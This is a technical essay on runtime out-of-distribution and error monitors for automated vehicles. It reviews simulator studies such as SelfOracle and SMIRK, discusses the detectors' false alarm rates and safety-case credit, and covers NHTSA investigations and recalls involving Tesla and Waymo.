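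That last figure depends on how they measured it. They trained a linear classifier on the network's late features, using both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and treated its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as unavoidable for any method based on those features. A non-linear classifier might do better, as might one trained on other layers. Yatbaz and colleagues note that in object detectors that use lidar, early layers are more informative for monitoring than the final ones because their finer spatial resolution suits sparse measurements. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to trust the standard scores, but weaker evidence of a limit on what any monitor could extract from a network.

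### Which requirement each kind of detector can support

Safety engineers have a good reply to the argument against OoD detection, which is that the error rates in a safety case hold only for the conditions that the tests represent. Suppose the shuttle drives into a carnival parade, and the network draws a correct box around every person in costume. An ideal error monitor would raise no alarm. But the tests contained no carnival costumes, so nobody knows how often the network misses people who wear them. An OoD alarm would show that the measured error rate no longer applies. The manufacturer can then record the scene and extend the tests, or have the shuttle slow down.

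Zimmermann and colleagues' results support this reply, because their error monitor lost most of its advantage on unfamiliar images. A manufacturer that relies on an error monitor also needs to know when the monitor's test results no longer apply.

Guérin and colleagues cite evidence that almost every new image differs from the training images in some respect, so a requirement to detect images "unlike the tests" is too vague. The manufacturer has to name the differences that matter and show that the detector responds to them. Li and colleagues add that developers deliberately train networks to ignore changes in weather and lighting, which makes those changes harder to detect from the network's output. A rain sensor or a check on the raw image may be a better way to detect weather outside the operational design domain (ODD).

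*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* treats ODD monitors, OoD detectors and out-of-model-scope monitors as complementary, and reserves the term "OoD threat" for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD. For the shuttle, this division leads to different requirements:

| Monitor | Requirement it can support | Evidence the safety case needs |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | The shuttle operates only on approved streets and in permitted weather | Tests at each limit of the ODD |
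| OoD detector | The shuttle records or reacts to inputs that its tests did not represent | Detection rates for named groups of unfamiliar inputs, and alarms per hour |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | Missed people without an alarm stay below a set rate | The share of dangerous misses caught in time, measured again for each version of the network |

The requirement that limits how often the pedestrian network misses pedestrians is closest to the last row. An OoD detector can help meet it only to the extent that tests show the inputs on which the network misses pedestrians are the unfamiliar ones.

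Terms vary between authors, so a safety case should define its own. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope when the network's internal features lack the content on which its output normally depends. By that definition, an input can be out of scope even when the output is correct, if the network produced it without that content.

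In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the incorrect predictions they detect, but also testing them separately against each type of threat that the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor's performance can vary between types. The types they list are errors on familiar data, new classes, changes in image quality, known objects with unusual attributes or in unusual situations, and adversarial inputs. The person on the canopied scooter is a known object with unusual attributes. The choice of fallback also depends on the type of threat. A backup sensor can help when fog spoils the camera image, but Ferreira and colleagues do not expect it to solve the problem of unusual attributes.

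Ferreira and colleagues also show why it is hard to turn a vehicle-level goal into a requirement on a monitor. An emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. They point out that a simple laser sensor cannot distinguish the two, and that a car that stopped for every object it sensed would be far too cautious. A camera network can distinguish them, but the monitor is meant to catch that network's errors.

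## Simulated driving and the SMIRK safety case

Unlike a recorded drive, a simulated one can change when the detector raises an alarm. Engineers can run the same scene twice, once with the alarm connected to the brakes and once without. For the shuttle, they could send the canopied scooter across the road a thousand times, at different distances and in different rain, and sort the pairs of runs by how they end:

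| | Crash with the detector | No crash with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash without the detector** | The detector did not help | Avoided crash |
| **No crash without the detector** | Added crash | Any braking after an alarm was needless |

The detector's contribution in that scene is the number of crashes it avoids minus the number it adds. The last cell gives the number of needless interventions.

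Driving also reveals failures that tests on images miss. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Haq and colleagues to argue that tests of the network alone cannot detect many safety violations. For example, a series of small steering errors can take a car off the road even if no single steering angle is badly wrong. Image tests can also count harmless errors. In the paper's tests, a predicted box around a pedestrian counted as a false detection if it overlapped too little with the true box, even though braking for that pedestrian would have been correct.

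### Predicting crashes from unfamiliar images

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether unfamiliar camera images give warning of a crash. They used Udacity's driving simulator and three neural networks that steer a car from its camera images. The networks had learned to drive on three tracks in sunshine and could complete several laps there without leaving the road. The team then ran 72 two-lap simulations, nine in sunshine and 63 with darkness, rain, snow, fog, or darkness combined with one of the other three. The intensity of these added conditions rose and fell over a minute.

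Their detector, SelfOracle, had several versions, and the one that predicted the most crashes used a variational autoencoder. SelfOracle averages the reconstruction error over recent frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the errors on the training images. They then set the threshold at the error that only 5% of normal images should exceed, or 1% for a stricter setting.

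An alarm counted as a correct prediction if it came in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The four seconds stand for the time that a fallback would need. The variational autoencoder had these results, with false alarms given as a share of the windows that no crash followed:

| Expected false alarm rate | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in darkness and bad weather |
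|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% (405 of 526) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% (294 of 526) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the results table shows 4.6% in sunshine at that setting. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a 4.6% rate means roughly 55 false alarms an hour in good weather. The stricter setting reduces this to two or three an hour but misses 44% of the crashes. Both rates come from only about three hours of sunny driving.

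A version with a recurrent network, which predicts each frame from the previous ones, had almost the same AUROC as the variational autoencoder (0.915 against 0.924). But at the 5% setting it predicted only 10% of the crashes, because few of its errors exceeded the threshold.

SelfOracle could predict crashes up to six seconds ahead, and its performance fell only slightly as the required warning time grew. Stocco and Calzana warn that this may be because conditions on the tracks worsened gradually and the images looked odd long before the car crashed. The images would not show such early signs if a person stepped out from behind a parked van.

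The experiment also suits an OoD detector unusually well. The networks could already drive safely in sunshine, so nearly all their failures happened in unfamiliar conditions. In the hazard-rate formula, this corresponds to a failure rate of zero on familiar inputs, which no real pedestrian network can achieve. The alarms also had no effect on the car, because the team scored recordings of the simulated drives and left the fallback to future work. The 77% is therefore a detection rate and does not measure how many crashes a fallback would have prevented.

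### Predicting crashes from the network's uncertainty

SelfOracle uses only the images, so it cannot directly detect when the driving network is performing poorly. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) instead measured the uncertainty of the driving network itself. It used the same simulator as the earlier study and one of that study's three networks, DAVE-2, a steering network designed by NVIDIA.

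The study compared Monte Carlo dropout with a deep ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a random selection of neurons each time. A deep ensemble runs several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting values. With either method, the monitor measures how much the resulting steering angles vary and raises an alarm when the variation exceeds a threshold set in normal driving.

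The test set had more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures. Some failures happened in unfamiliar weather. Others came from mutation testing, in which testers deliberately added defects to the driving network. A network with such a defect can fail in an ordinary scene, so these tests cover failures that the SelfOracle experiment left out. But as Popov and Strigini pointed out about all tests with injected faults, a monitor may respond differently to the defects that a real network has.

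The two methods detected 6% to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, a monitor based on maps of where the network directs its attention. They predicted most failures several seconds ahead. According to Grewal and colleagues, the deep ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, and the most successful method reached an $F_3$ score of 94%. This score combines the share $P$ of alarms that are correct with the share $R$ of failures detected, and gives much more weight to the second:

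$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

A score of 94% could mean that a monitor detects 93% of failures and raises no false alarms, or that it detects every failure but 39% of its alarms are false. A safety engineer would need to know the share of failures detected, the share of alarms that are false, and the number of false alarms per hour.

A short test without false alarms is also weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. If a monitor raises no false alarms in $T$ hours, and false alarms occur independently, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about $3/T$ per hour. After ten hours without a false alarm, the monitor might still raise one every three or four hours on average.

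Monte Carlo dropout required extra dropout layers in DAVE-2, so the monitored network differs slightly from the original. A comparison with and without the monitor would have to include any change these layers make to how the car drives.

Both studies report how many failures the monitors predicted, but a vehicle benefits only if the reaction succeeds. Guerin and colleagues (in their 53 pedestrian runs) and Xiong and colleagues (in their 2025 tests with staged collision courses) did let the monitor brake, so they could count the accidents it prevented. However, neither team used an OoD detector.

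### How retraining changes what a monitor prevents

Letting the monitor brake makes the two runs harder to compare, because they are no longer the same drive. If an early false alarm slows the car, it may never reach the situation in which it crashed in the other run. Terrosi and colleagues avoided this by replaying recorded drives and letting the monitor brake only immediately before the crash. This shows whether the monitor could have prevented that crash, but not what earlier braking might have caused or avoided.

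The drop in the share of crashes prevented, as the driving network improved, did the most harm to the safety of the whole car when they doubled the number of other vehicles:

| Version of the driving network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
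| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. To make the car as safe as it was with the second version, the monitor would have had to prevent 66% of the fifth version's crashes.

The false alarm rate also changed, although the monitor was unchanged. In the same traffic, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% of simulation steps with the first version of the network and in 0.8% with the fifth. A different driving style puts the car in different positions, and a monitor that measures distances rates some of these as more dangerous. The number of needless interventions therefore depends on the network, as the detection rate does.

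This monitor used conventional software and a different sensor, so it was about as independent of the network as a monitor can be. Many OoD detectors compute their scores from the network's own confidence or features, so retraining the network changes both the failures they have to catch and the scores they give. A separate autoencoder's scores would stay the same, but the network's failures would still change. In either case, a detector's contribution measured with one version of the network doesn't carry over to the next.

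Retraining on alarms could make the effect stronger. If the shuttle's engineers train the next network on scenes that triggered the OoD detector, the network improves mostly where the detector already worked, and the detector misses a larger share of the remaining failures. The shuttle may well become safer, but the detector contributes less to that safety than before. Terrosi and colleagues raise a similar question about using a monitor's alerts in training and leave it to future research.

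### SMIRK's requirements

Unlike the studies so far, SMIRK has a safety requirement to meet. It is a pedestrian emergency braking system that Borg and colleagues built for Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator. They published its code, its data and a complete safety case for the machine-learning component, so it is one of the few systems where anyone can trace an OoD detector from the hazard analysis to the test results.

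SMIRK assists a human driver, who remains responsible for the car. Its operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line or stands still.

The hazard analysis found two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

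Each hazard led to a requirement on the pedestrian recognition component. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement makes OoD detection itself a safety requirement, whereas the shuttle's engineers wanted to use a detector to support a requirement on the network.

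Borg and colleagues then set numerical limits, mostly adapted from the same work by Gauerhof and colleagues that supplied the shuttle's requirement. Within 80 m, the component must identify at least 93% of pedestrians, place them within 50 cm of their true position, and produce at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images. Within 50 m, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. It must process at least ten images a second.

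### A detector that cancels braking

When the radar detects an imminent collision, SMIRK passes the camera image to a small version of the object detector YOLOv5. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether the part of the image inside the bounding box resembles the training data. Simple rules then check whether the detection is physically plausible. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

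An alarm from SMIRK's autoencoder therefore stops the car from braking, which is the opposite of an alarm's effect on the shuttle. The detector can prevent ghost braking, but it can't help SMIRK find more pedestrians and may make it ignore some. It runs only after YOLOv5 has found a pedestrian, so it can't warn of one that YOLOv5 has missed.

The team first gave the autoencoder the entire image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object on the road changed the total error too little because the background made up most of the picture. The final version receives only the area inside the box, stretched to a standard shape, and rejects the object if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. The team chose this threshold so that the number of rejected images roughly equalled the number of unfamiliar ones in the validation data. It therefore depends on the mix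 of images in that dataset, not on the two hazards.

The autoencoder could not tell people from other objects at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 m away. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating that object as an anomaly regardless of later images, so a single wrong rejection could prevent emergency braking for a pedestrian.

The unfamiliar objects that cross the road in place of a pedestrian are five plain shapes from the simulator's catalogue. The team used cylinders during development, spheres and cones for internal tests, and cubes and pyramids for the final verification. Of the eight pedestrian models, the team trained the networks on a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in business clothes. The verification used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

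Using different pedestrian models for training and verification is good practice because it prevents the networks from memorising the figures they will be tested on. But it also means that both the shapes and the pedestrians in the verification data are unfamiliar, although the car should brake only for the pedestrians. The autoencoder measures only how unfamiliar an object looks, so it can't directly distinguish a shape from a new pedestrian when it rejects one.

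### What the detector changed in the SMIRK tests

A separate team carried out the verification on 208,884 simulated images. Borg and colleagues report the results with and without the autoencoder, so its effect on individual images is clear:

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
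| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

YOLOv5 alone produced too many false detections, and the autoencoder brought them well below the limit. This is direct evidence that an OoD detector can help a component meet an allocated requirement.

The same detector made the other three results worse. The requirement on sequences allows two or more misses in at most 1% of them, but the tests applied a limit of 3%. Under the 1% limit, YOLOv5 passes alone but fails when combined with the autoencoder.

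Within 80 m, the autoencoder removed 307 false detections but caused the system to miss 2,762 more pedestrians, about nine for every false detection removed. In the internal tests, it had removed 431 false detections and added only 20 misses, so an engineer who relied on those tests would have thought the autoencoder had almost no side effects.

The difference comes mostly from one pedestrian model. Of the 2,762 new misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. In all of them, the pedestrian was within 50 m of the car. If the three models appear equally often at that distance, SMIRK missed 8% to 9% of the construction worker's images there. This is above the 7% limit, although the average over all three models is 3.2%. Another requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

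Borg and colleagues analyse the child separately as the most troublesome case, because most of the network's long-range errors involve children, and they find the requirements met. They do not analyse the construction worker separately. The likely explanation is that no one in the training images wore work clothes. Road workers are inside the ODD and are often near traffic, and YOLOv5 had recognised this one almost every time.

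On the shuttle, an unusual-looking person might trigger an alarm that slows the vehicle, but in SMIRK the alarm makes the car ignore the person. A detector with a good AUROC for new kinds of object would have the same problem in SMIRK, because a new kind of pedestrian also counts as unfamiliar.

### Whether the driving tests isolate the detector

The team also tested the complete system in 38 simulated driving scenarios. In 25 of them, the car was on course to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided the collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), and braking barely reduced the speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 m/s before the impact. In the remaining 13 scenarios, a plain shape crossed the road, and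 SMIRK did not brake in any of them. Further runs that varied the distances and speeds by up to 10% also passed.

These tests compare a car that has SMIRK with a car that does nothing. Borg and colleagues report no drives with SMIRK on and the autoencoder off, so the tests don't show how many cases of ghost braking the autoencoder prevented. In verification images that contained no pedestrian, YOLOv5 alone wrongly reported one only about 7% of the time, so it might have ignored many of the 13 shapes even without the autoencoder.

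The simulated tests also can't show how often the out-of-distribution detector cancels necessary braking. Only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios used the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four. If SMIRK failed to brake for the worker in one encounter out of 12, it would still brake in all four trials about 70% of the time.

The evaluation also doesn't compare SMIRK with YOLOv5 alone at a higher confidence threshold. SMIRK accepts a detection when the network's confidence exceeds 0.448. Raising this threshold would also have removed some false detections and caused some misses, but without a second network. If a higher threshold had met the limit with fewer than 2,762 additional misses, the autoencoder would have made SMIRK worse than the simpler solution. The code and data are public, so other researchers could run both comparisons.

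### The detector's place in the safety argument

The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. The method breaks the main claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. For SMIRK, the evidence consists of 34 documents and other items.

The autoencoder supports two claims in the argument. One is that the component rejects input unlike its training data. The other is that the system remains safe in operation because it monitors its inputs and outputs for errors and responds acceptably. Borg and colleagues define the acceptable response as not braking and leaving the human driver in control.

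The credit given to the detector therefore depends on the driver. The hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can brake, and ghost braking as hardly controllable. Those ratings can make it reasonable to accept several missed images to avoid one false detection. In a shuttle with no driver, nobody would brake for the missed pedestrian, and the same detector with the same test results would probably get no credit. A manufacturer that adapted SMIRK's safety case for a driverless vehicle would have to reverse the detector's effect and test it again.

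The argument also includes the detector's presence as a solution but gives no figure for how much it reduces the rate of either hazard. In tests on images, the component meets numerical limits taken from earlier work and a feasibility study. Nothing connects 0.1 false detections per 100 images to a tolerable number of ghost brakings per hour of driving.

### The Chalmers thesis with Volvo Cars

*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a more recent master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology supervised by an engineer at Volvo Cars, also uses simulated images but tests the detector at an earlier stage of development. Chen and Wang trained the YOLOv5 network on 32,608 street images from seven maps in the simulator CARLA and built a monitor for it. The monitor measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the network's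 internal features for an image and those of the training data. If the distance is too large, the system withholds the image from the rest of the network and writes a failure report.

Because the monitor reuses features that YOLOv5 computes anyway, it should add little computing time. SelfOracle and SMIRK's autoencoder both need a second network.

Chen and Wang tested it on images from the different maps, on copies with more than 20 levels of noise or blocky distortion to imitate dirty or damaged cameras, and on ordinary photographs from COCO, a public image collection. YOLOv5's performance generally fell as the distance grew, and irrelevant images, such as photographs of animals, were far from the training data.

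The correlation is useful because it links the distance to the network's errors as well as to novelty. However, the data range from clean streets to badly damaged images, and a trend can be strong over such a wide range even if the distance is useless for ranking ordinary street scenes. The shuttle's engineers would care most about ordinary scenes, which make up nearly all of its driving. The thesis used the simulator to produce images and did not connect the monitor to a moving car, so it does not count avoided crashes or needless braking.

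In the animal test, the monitor may have responded partly to the difference between rendered images and photographs, since the training images came from a simulator and COCO consists of real photographs. A photograph of an ordinary street might also have been far from the training data. Chen and Wang leave tests in real vehicles to future work.

### The gap between simulated and real images

Any OoD detector trained in a simulator is difficult to transfer to real camera images, because it responds to differences from its training images, and real images differ from simulated ones in texture, lighting, noise and lens effects. SMIRK's autoencoder might reject every pedestrian in real images. The engineers would then have to retrain it on real images, and the new detector's detection and false alarm rates would be unknown.

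Simulated tests probably understate the false alarm rate. In SMIRK's simulated world, almost nothing varies except the clouds, and only scripted objects appear. Stocco and Calzana measured their false alarm rate in sunshine on the same three tracks that supplied the training images. A real shuttle passes new shop windows, parked vehicles and roadworks every day, and a detector could flag any of them even when the network handles them well.

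The simulations also simplify the unfamiliar conditions. In the Udacity experiment, a game engine draws rain as particles. Real rain also leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road, which could make rain easier to detect or harder for the network to handle. A pyramid moving across a country road is a poor substitute for a fallen mattress or a person under a canopy.

Other sensors have the same problem. All of SMIRK's pedestrians share one radar signature, and all the shapes share another, much simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests.

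Borg and colleagues report that in their earlier work, very similar test scenarios produced considerably different results in two simulators. They also cite research that found discrepancies between simulated and physical tests, and recommend comparing SMIRK with tests in a controlled real environment.

Simulation can provide good evidence about how a shuttle reacts to an alarm. Its ability to stop within 10 m depends on its speed, its brakes and the road surface, and engineers can check a simulator's braking model against a few runs on a test track. Detection and false alarm rates need images from real cameras, because the alarm depends on the details of the image. A test track with one canopy in one kind of rain can't establish how often the canopy would trigger the alarm in traffic.

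## Evidence from vehicles on the road

Manufacturers are in the best position to know how often a run-time detector raises an alarm and how often it misses a failure, because their vehicles' cameras operate in real traffic for millions of hours. But no manufacturer appears to have published a detection rate, an alarm rate per hour or a success rate for the fallback.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) encourages companies to publish safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary, and each company decides whether to include error rates. The self-assessments cover system safety, the operational design domain (ODD), validation and data recording. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, a review of research on rapid updates to automated vehicles, count 28 companies that link to a self-assessment or a safety page. Most of the public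 detail about detection in vehicles on the road comes from defect investigations and recalls, which start after something has gone wrong.

### Tesla's detector for degraded camera views

The closest public case to an OoD detector in service is the degradation detection system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. Tesla added the detection system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It is meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras' view, and to warn the driver in time to respond. It monitors visibility rather than unfamiliar objects, and NHTSA does not call it an OoD detector. But like an OoD detector, it compares a confidence value with a threshold and raises an alarm, and the main fallback is the driver.

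NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. It had identified nine crashes by 18 March 2026, when it closed the first stage of the investigation. One person died in these crashes and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, in the crashes the agency reviewed. NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's answers, and in each of those FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

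Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. This figure doesn't show what share of dangerous situations the new version detects, because an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it, and the sample contains only crashes. The investigation file would list the same nine crashes whether the alerts had helped drivers through 891 of 900 dangerous losses of visibility (99%) or only one of ten (10%).

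NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, expanding it from 2.4 million vehicles to about 3.2 million. In a second notice under the same title, NHTSA said it was also concerned about the updated detector and listed six more incidents for analysis. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

In July 2026 it sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Many of them concern the quantities in the hazard-rate formula:

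| Quantity | What NHTSA asked Tesla for |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the detector, with their thresholds |
| Time left to react | The intervals between the obstruction coming into view, its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver |
| Success of the fallback | Studies of how fast drivers react when they have to intervene |
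| Unneeded alarms | Changes that reduced false detections and needless braking, and any increase in missed detections that followed |
| Net contribution | The expected and actual reduction in the crash rate from each change |
| Exposure | Miles driven each month in each driving mode |

Complete answers would be the best evidence yet on what a run-time detector contributes on the road. But the requested counts of true and false positives seem to come from labelled test data, so they would measure how well the detector recognises fog or glare, but not what share of dangerous failures it catches.

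The letter also shows how an unchanged detector's contribution to safety can change. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If fewer drivers noticed the new alert, the fallback succeeded less often. Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance from glare. If it does, detection rates measured before Tesla introduced it no longer apply. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds.

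Tesla originally had to reply by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on individual crashes, false positives and crash reduction. As of late 2026, public documents showed no recall or final finding from the investigation, and none of the figures in the table was public.

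*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, and they may stay undisclosed because Tesla can ask NHTSA to treat its answers as confidential. An out-of-distribution detector can add the hazard of needless stops in live lanes, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether an alarm played any part in these two crashes.

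### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over, and in 2026 they repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo describes the defect, lists 13 events. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones.

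Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. The detection acts as an alarm and slowing down is a mild fallback, but Waymo does not say how often the alarm is right.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the problem returned, with at least eight similar events between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November, and a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo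 was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes and said that no collisions or injuries had resulted from these events, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

None of these accounts lists an OoD detector as a cause. According to Waymo's first recall report, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. A detector on the perception network could at most have helped with the recognition failures. A car that recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else had the wrong priorities, and the report does not give the number of the seven Bay Area cars that did this.

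Other robotaxi incidents also involve more than perception. The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Each camera frame might have looked ordinary, because the difficulty was keeping track of the officer over time. An earlier crash severely injured a pedestrian and led California to suspend the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise. Nouri and colleagues note that the car's perception system had detected both the pedestrian and the vehicle alongside. They say part of the problem was weak recognition of nearby incidents and an inaccurate model of the scene after the crash.

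A Waymo recall in the spring concerned software that, according to NHTSA, may let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. If the car slows because it has noticed the water, this would count as a successful detection even though the car still enters the water.

Waymo's recall report does not include the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the closed-lane events. The 13 spring events also happened on only three days. Because the cars share software, a closure that one car handles badly can cause the same failure in every car that passes it, which makes these events much weaker evidence than 13 independent ones. We also can't tell whether the June update helped. There were 13 listed events in about five weeks of spring and at least eight in about five weeks of autumn, but the counts aren't comparable without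 the freeway mileage for each period.

### What Waymo's crash comparison measures

Despite the recalls, Waymo says its cars do better than statistically comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that injure people, Claims Journal reports.

This comparison is between the whole vehicle and a human driver, so the difference includes the effects of the sensors, maps, planning software, cautious speeds, remote assistance and Waymo's choice of roads. Waymo does not appear to have published a comparison of its cars with and without a particular detector.

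Suppose driverless cars have 20 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100. If the cars would have 30 without the out-of-distribution detector, it prevents a third of their crashes. If they would have 20.1 without it, it prevents less than 1%, and if they would have 18, it causes two extra crashes. In all three cases, the cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

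An injury-crash rate also leaves out failures that happened to hurt nobody, such as a car driving through a closed lane at night when no road workers were there.

### Shadow mode and fleet recording

A manufacturer can learn more about one detector by running it in a vehicle in shadow mode, where it records its output without acting on it. The shuttle's engineers would feed the OoD detector the same camera images as the driving network but leave its alarm disconnected from the planner. The detector would score each frame as the shuttle drives. Storing and sending all the video would be expensive, so the shuttle would keep only about the last 30 seconds in a buffer that new frames overwrite.

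When the score passes the threshold, a trigger saves the buffer and the next few seconds, and the shuttle later uploads the clip. People then label what was in the scene. The engineers compare these labels with the network's boxes to see whether the network was wrong, whether anyone was in danger and whether the alarm came early enough for the shuttle to brake. They can add other triggers, such as hard braking, a takeover by a safety driver, or a radar echo where the network drew no box.

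Shadow mode is a good way to measure alarms per hour. It uses continuous video from real streets, so engineers can count separate alarms instead of flagged frames, and a bad threshold endangers nobody. It cannot measure how well the fallback works or how much harm needless braking would cause, because the shuttle does not respond to alarms and the driver behind it therefore has nothing to react to.

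Missed failures are much harder to count than alarms, because an alarm triggers the vehicle to save the relevant frames. If the network misses a canopied scooter and the detector raises no alarm, the vehicle discards the buffered frames unless something else triggers a recording.

Suppose a fleet has 100 hazardous misses and the detector raises an alarm in 30 of them. Hard braking and radar echoes save 20, including 12 of those 30. The fleet then keeps recordings of 38 misses, and the detection rate that the engineers calculate depends on which ones they use:

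| Recordings | Hazardous misses | Misses with an alarm | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by the detector | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Saved by any trigger | 38 | 30 | 79% |
| Saved by braking or radar | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All driving | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The third row gives twice the true rate, even though the detector did not select those recordings. This is because, in this example, the misses that cause hard braking or a radar echo also tend to be the ones the detector flags. Different triggers could make the estimate too low.

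Recordings saved at random would remove this bias, but they would contain very few failures. At the $1.1\times10^{-5}$ hazardous failures per hour in the earlier example, one happens about every 91,000 hours. If the fleet saved a random 1% of its recordings, it would capture about one hazardous failure for every nine million hours of driving, and labellers would have to find it in 91,000 hours of video. A larger network could search the video for them, but it might miss the same canopied scooter.

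Even crashes, the most obvious failures, can be hard to find in fleet data. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, refers to many crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

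### Practical obstacles for manufacturers

Once a fleet has collected useful recordings, the manufacturer still has to act on them. Nouri, Berger and Törner, two engineers at Volvo Cars and a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, interviewed eight automotive practitioners for *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* (2022) and identified nine obstacles. Most concern the work that a change triggers.

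Before each change, engineers must analyse which other parts of the vehicle and its safety evidence it would affect. This takes so long that companies tend to collect several changes and analyse them together, which delays both the update and the field data it would produce. A hazard analysis takes weeks to months, and even a slight change to the permitted speed range can require a new one. If alarms from the shuttle fleet led engineers to change the operational design domain (ODD), they could have to do the same work.

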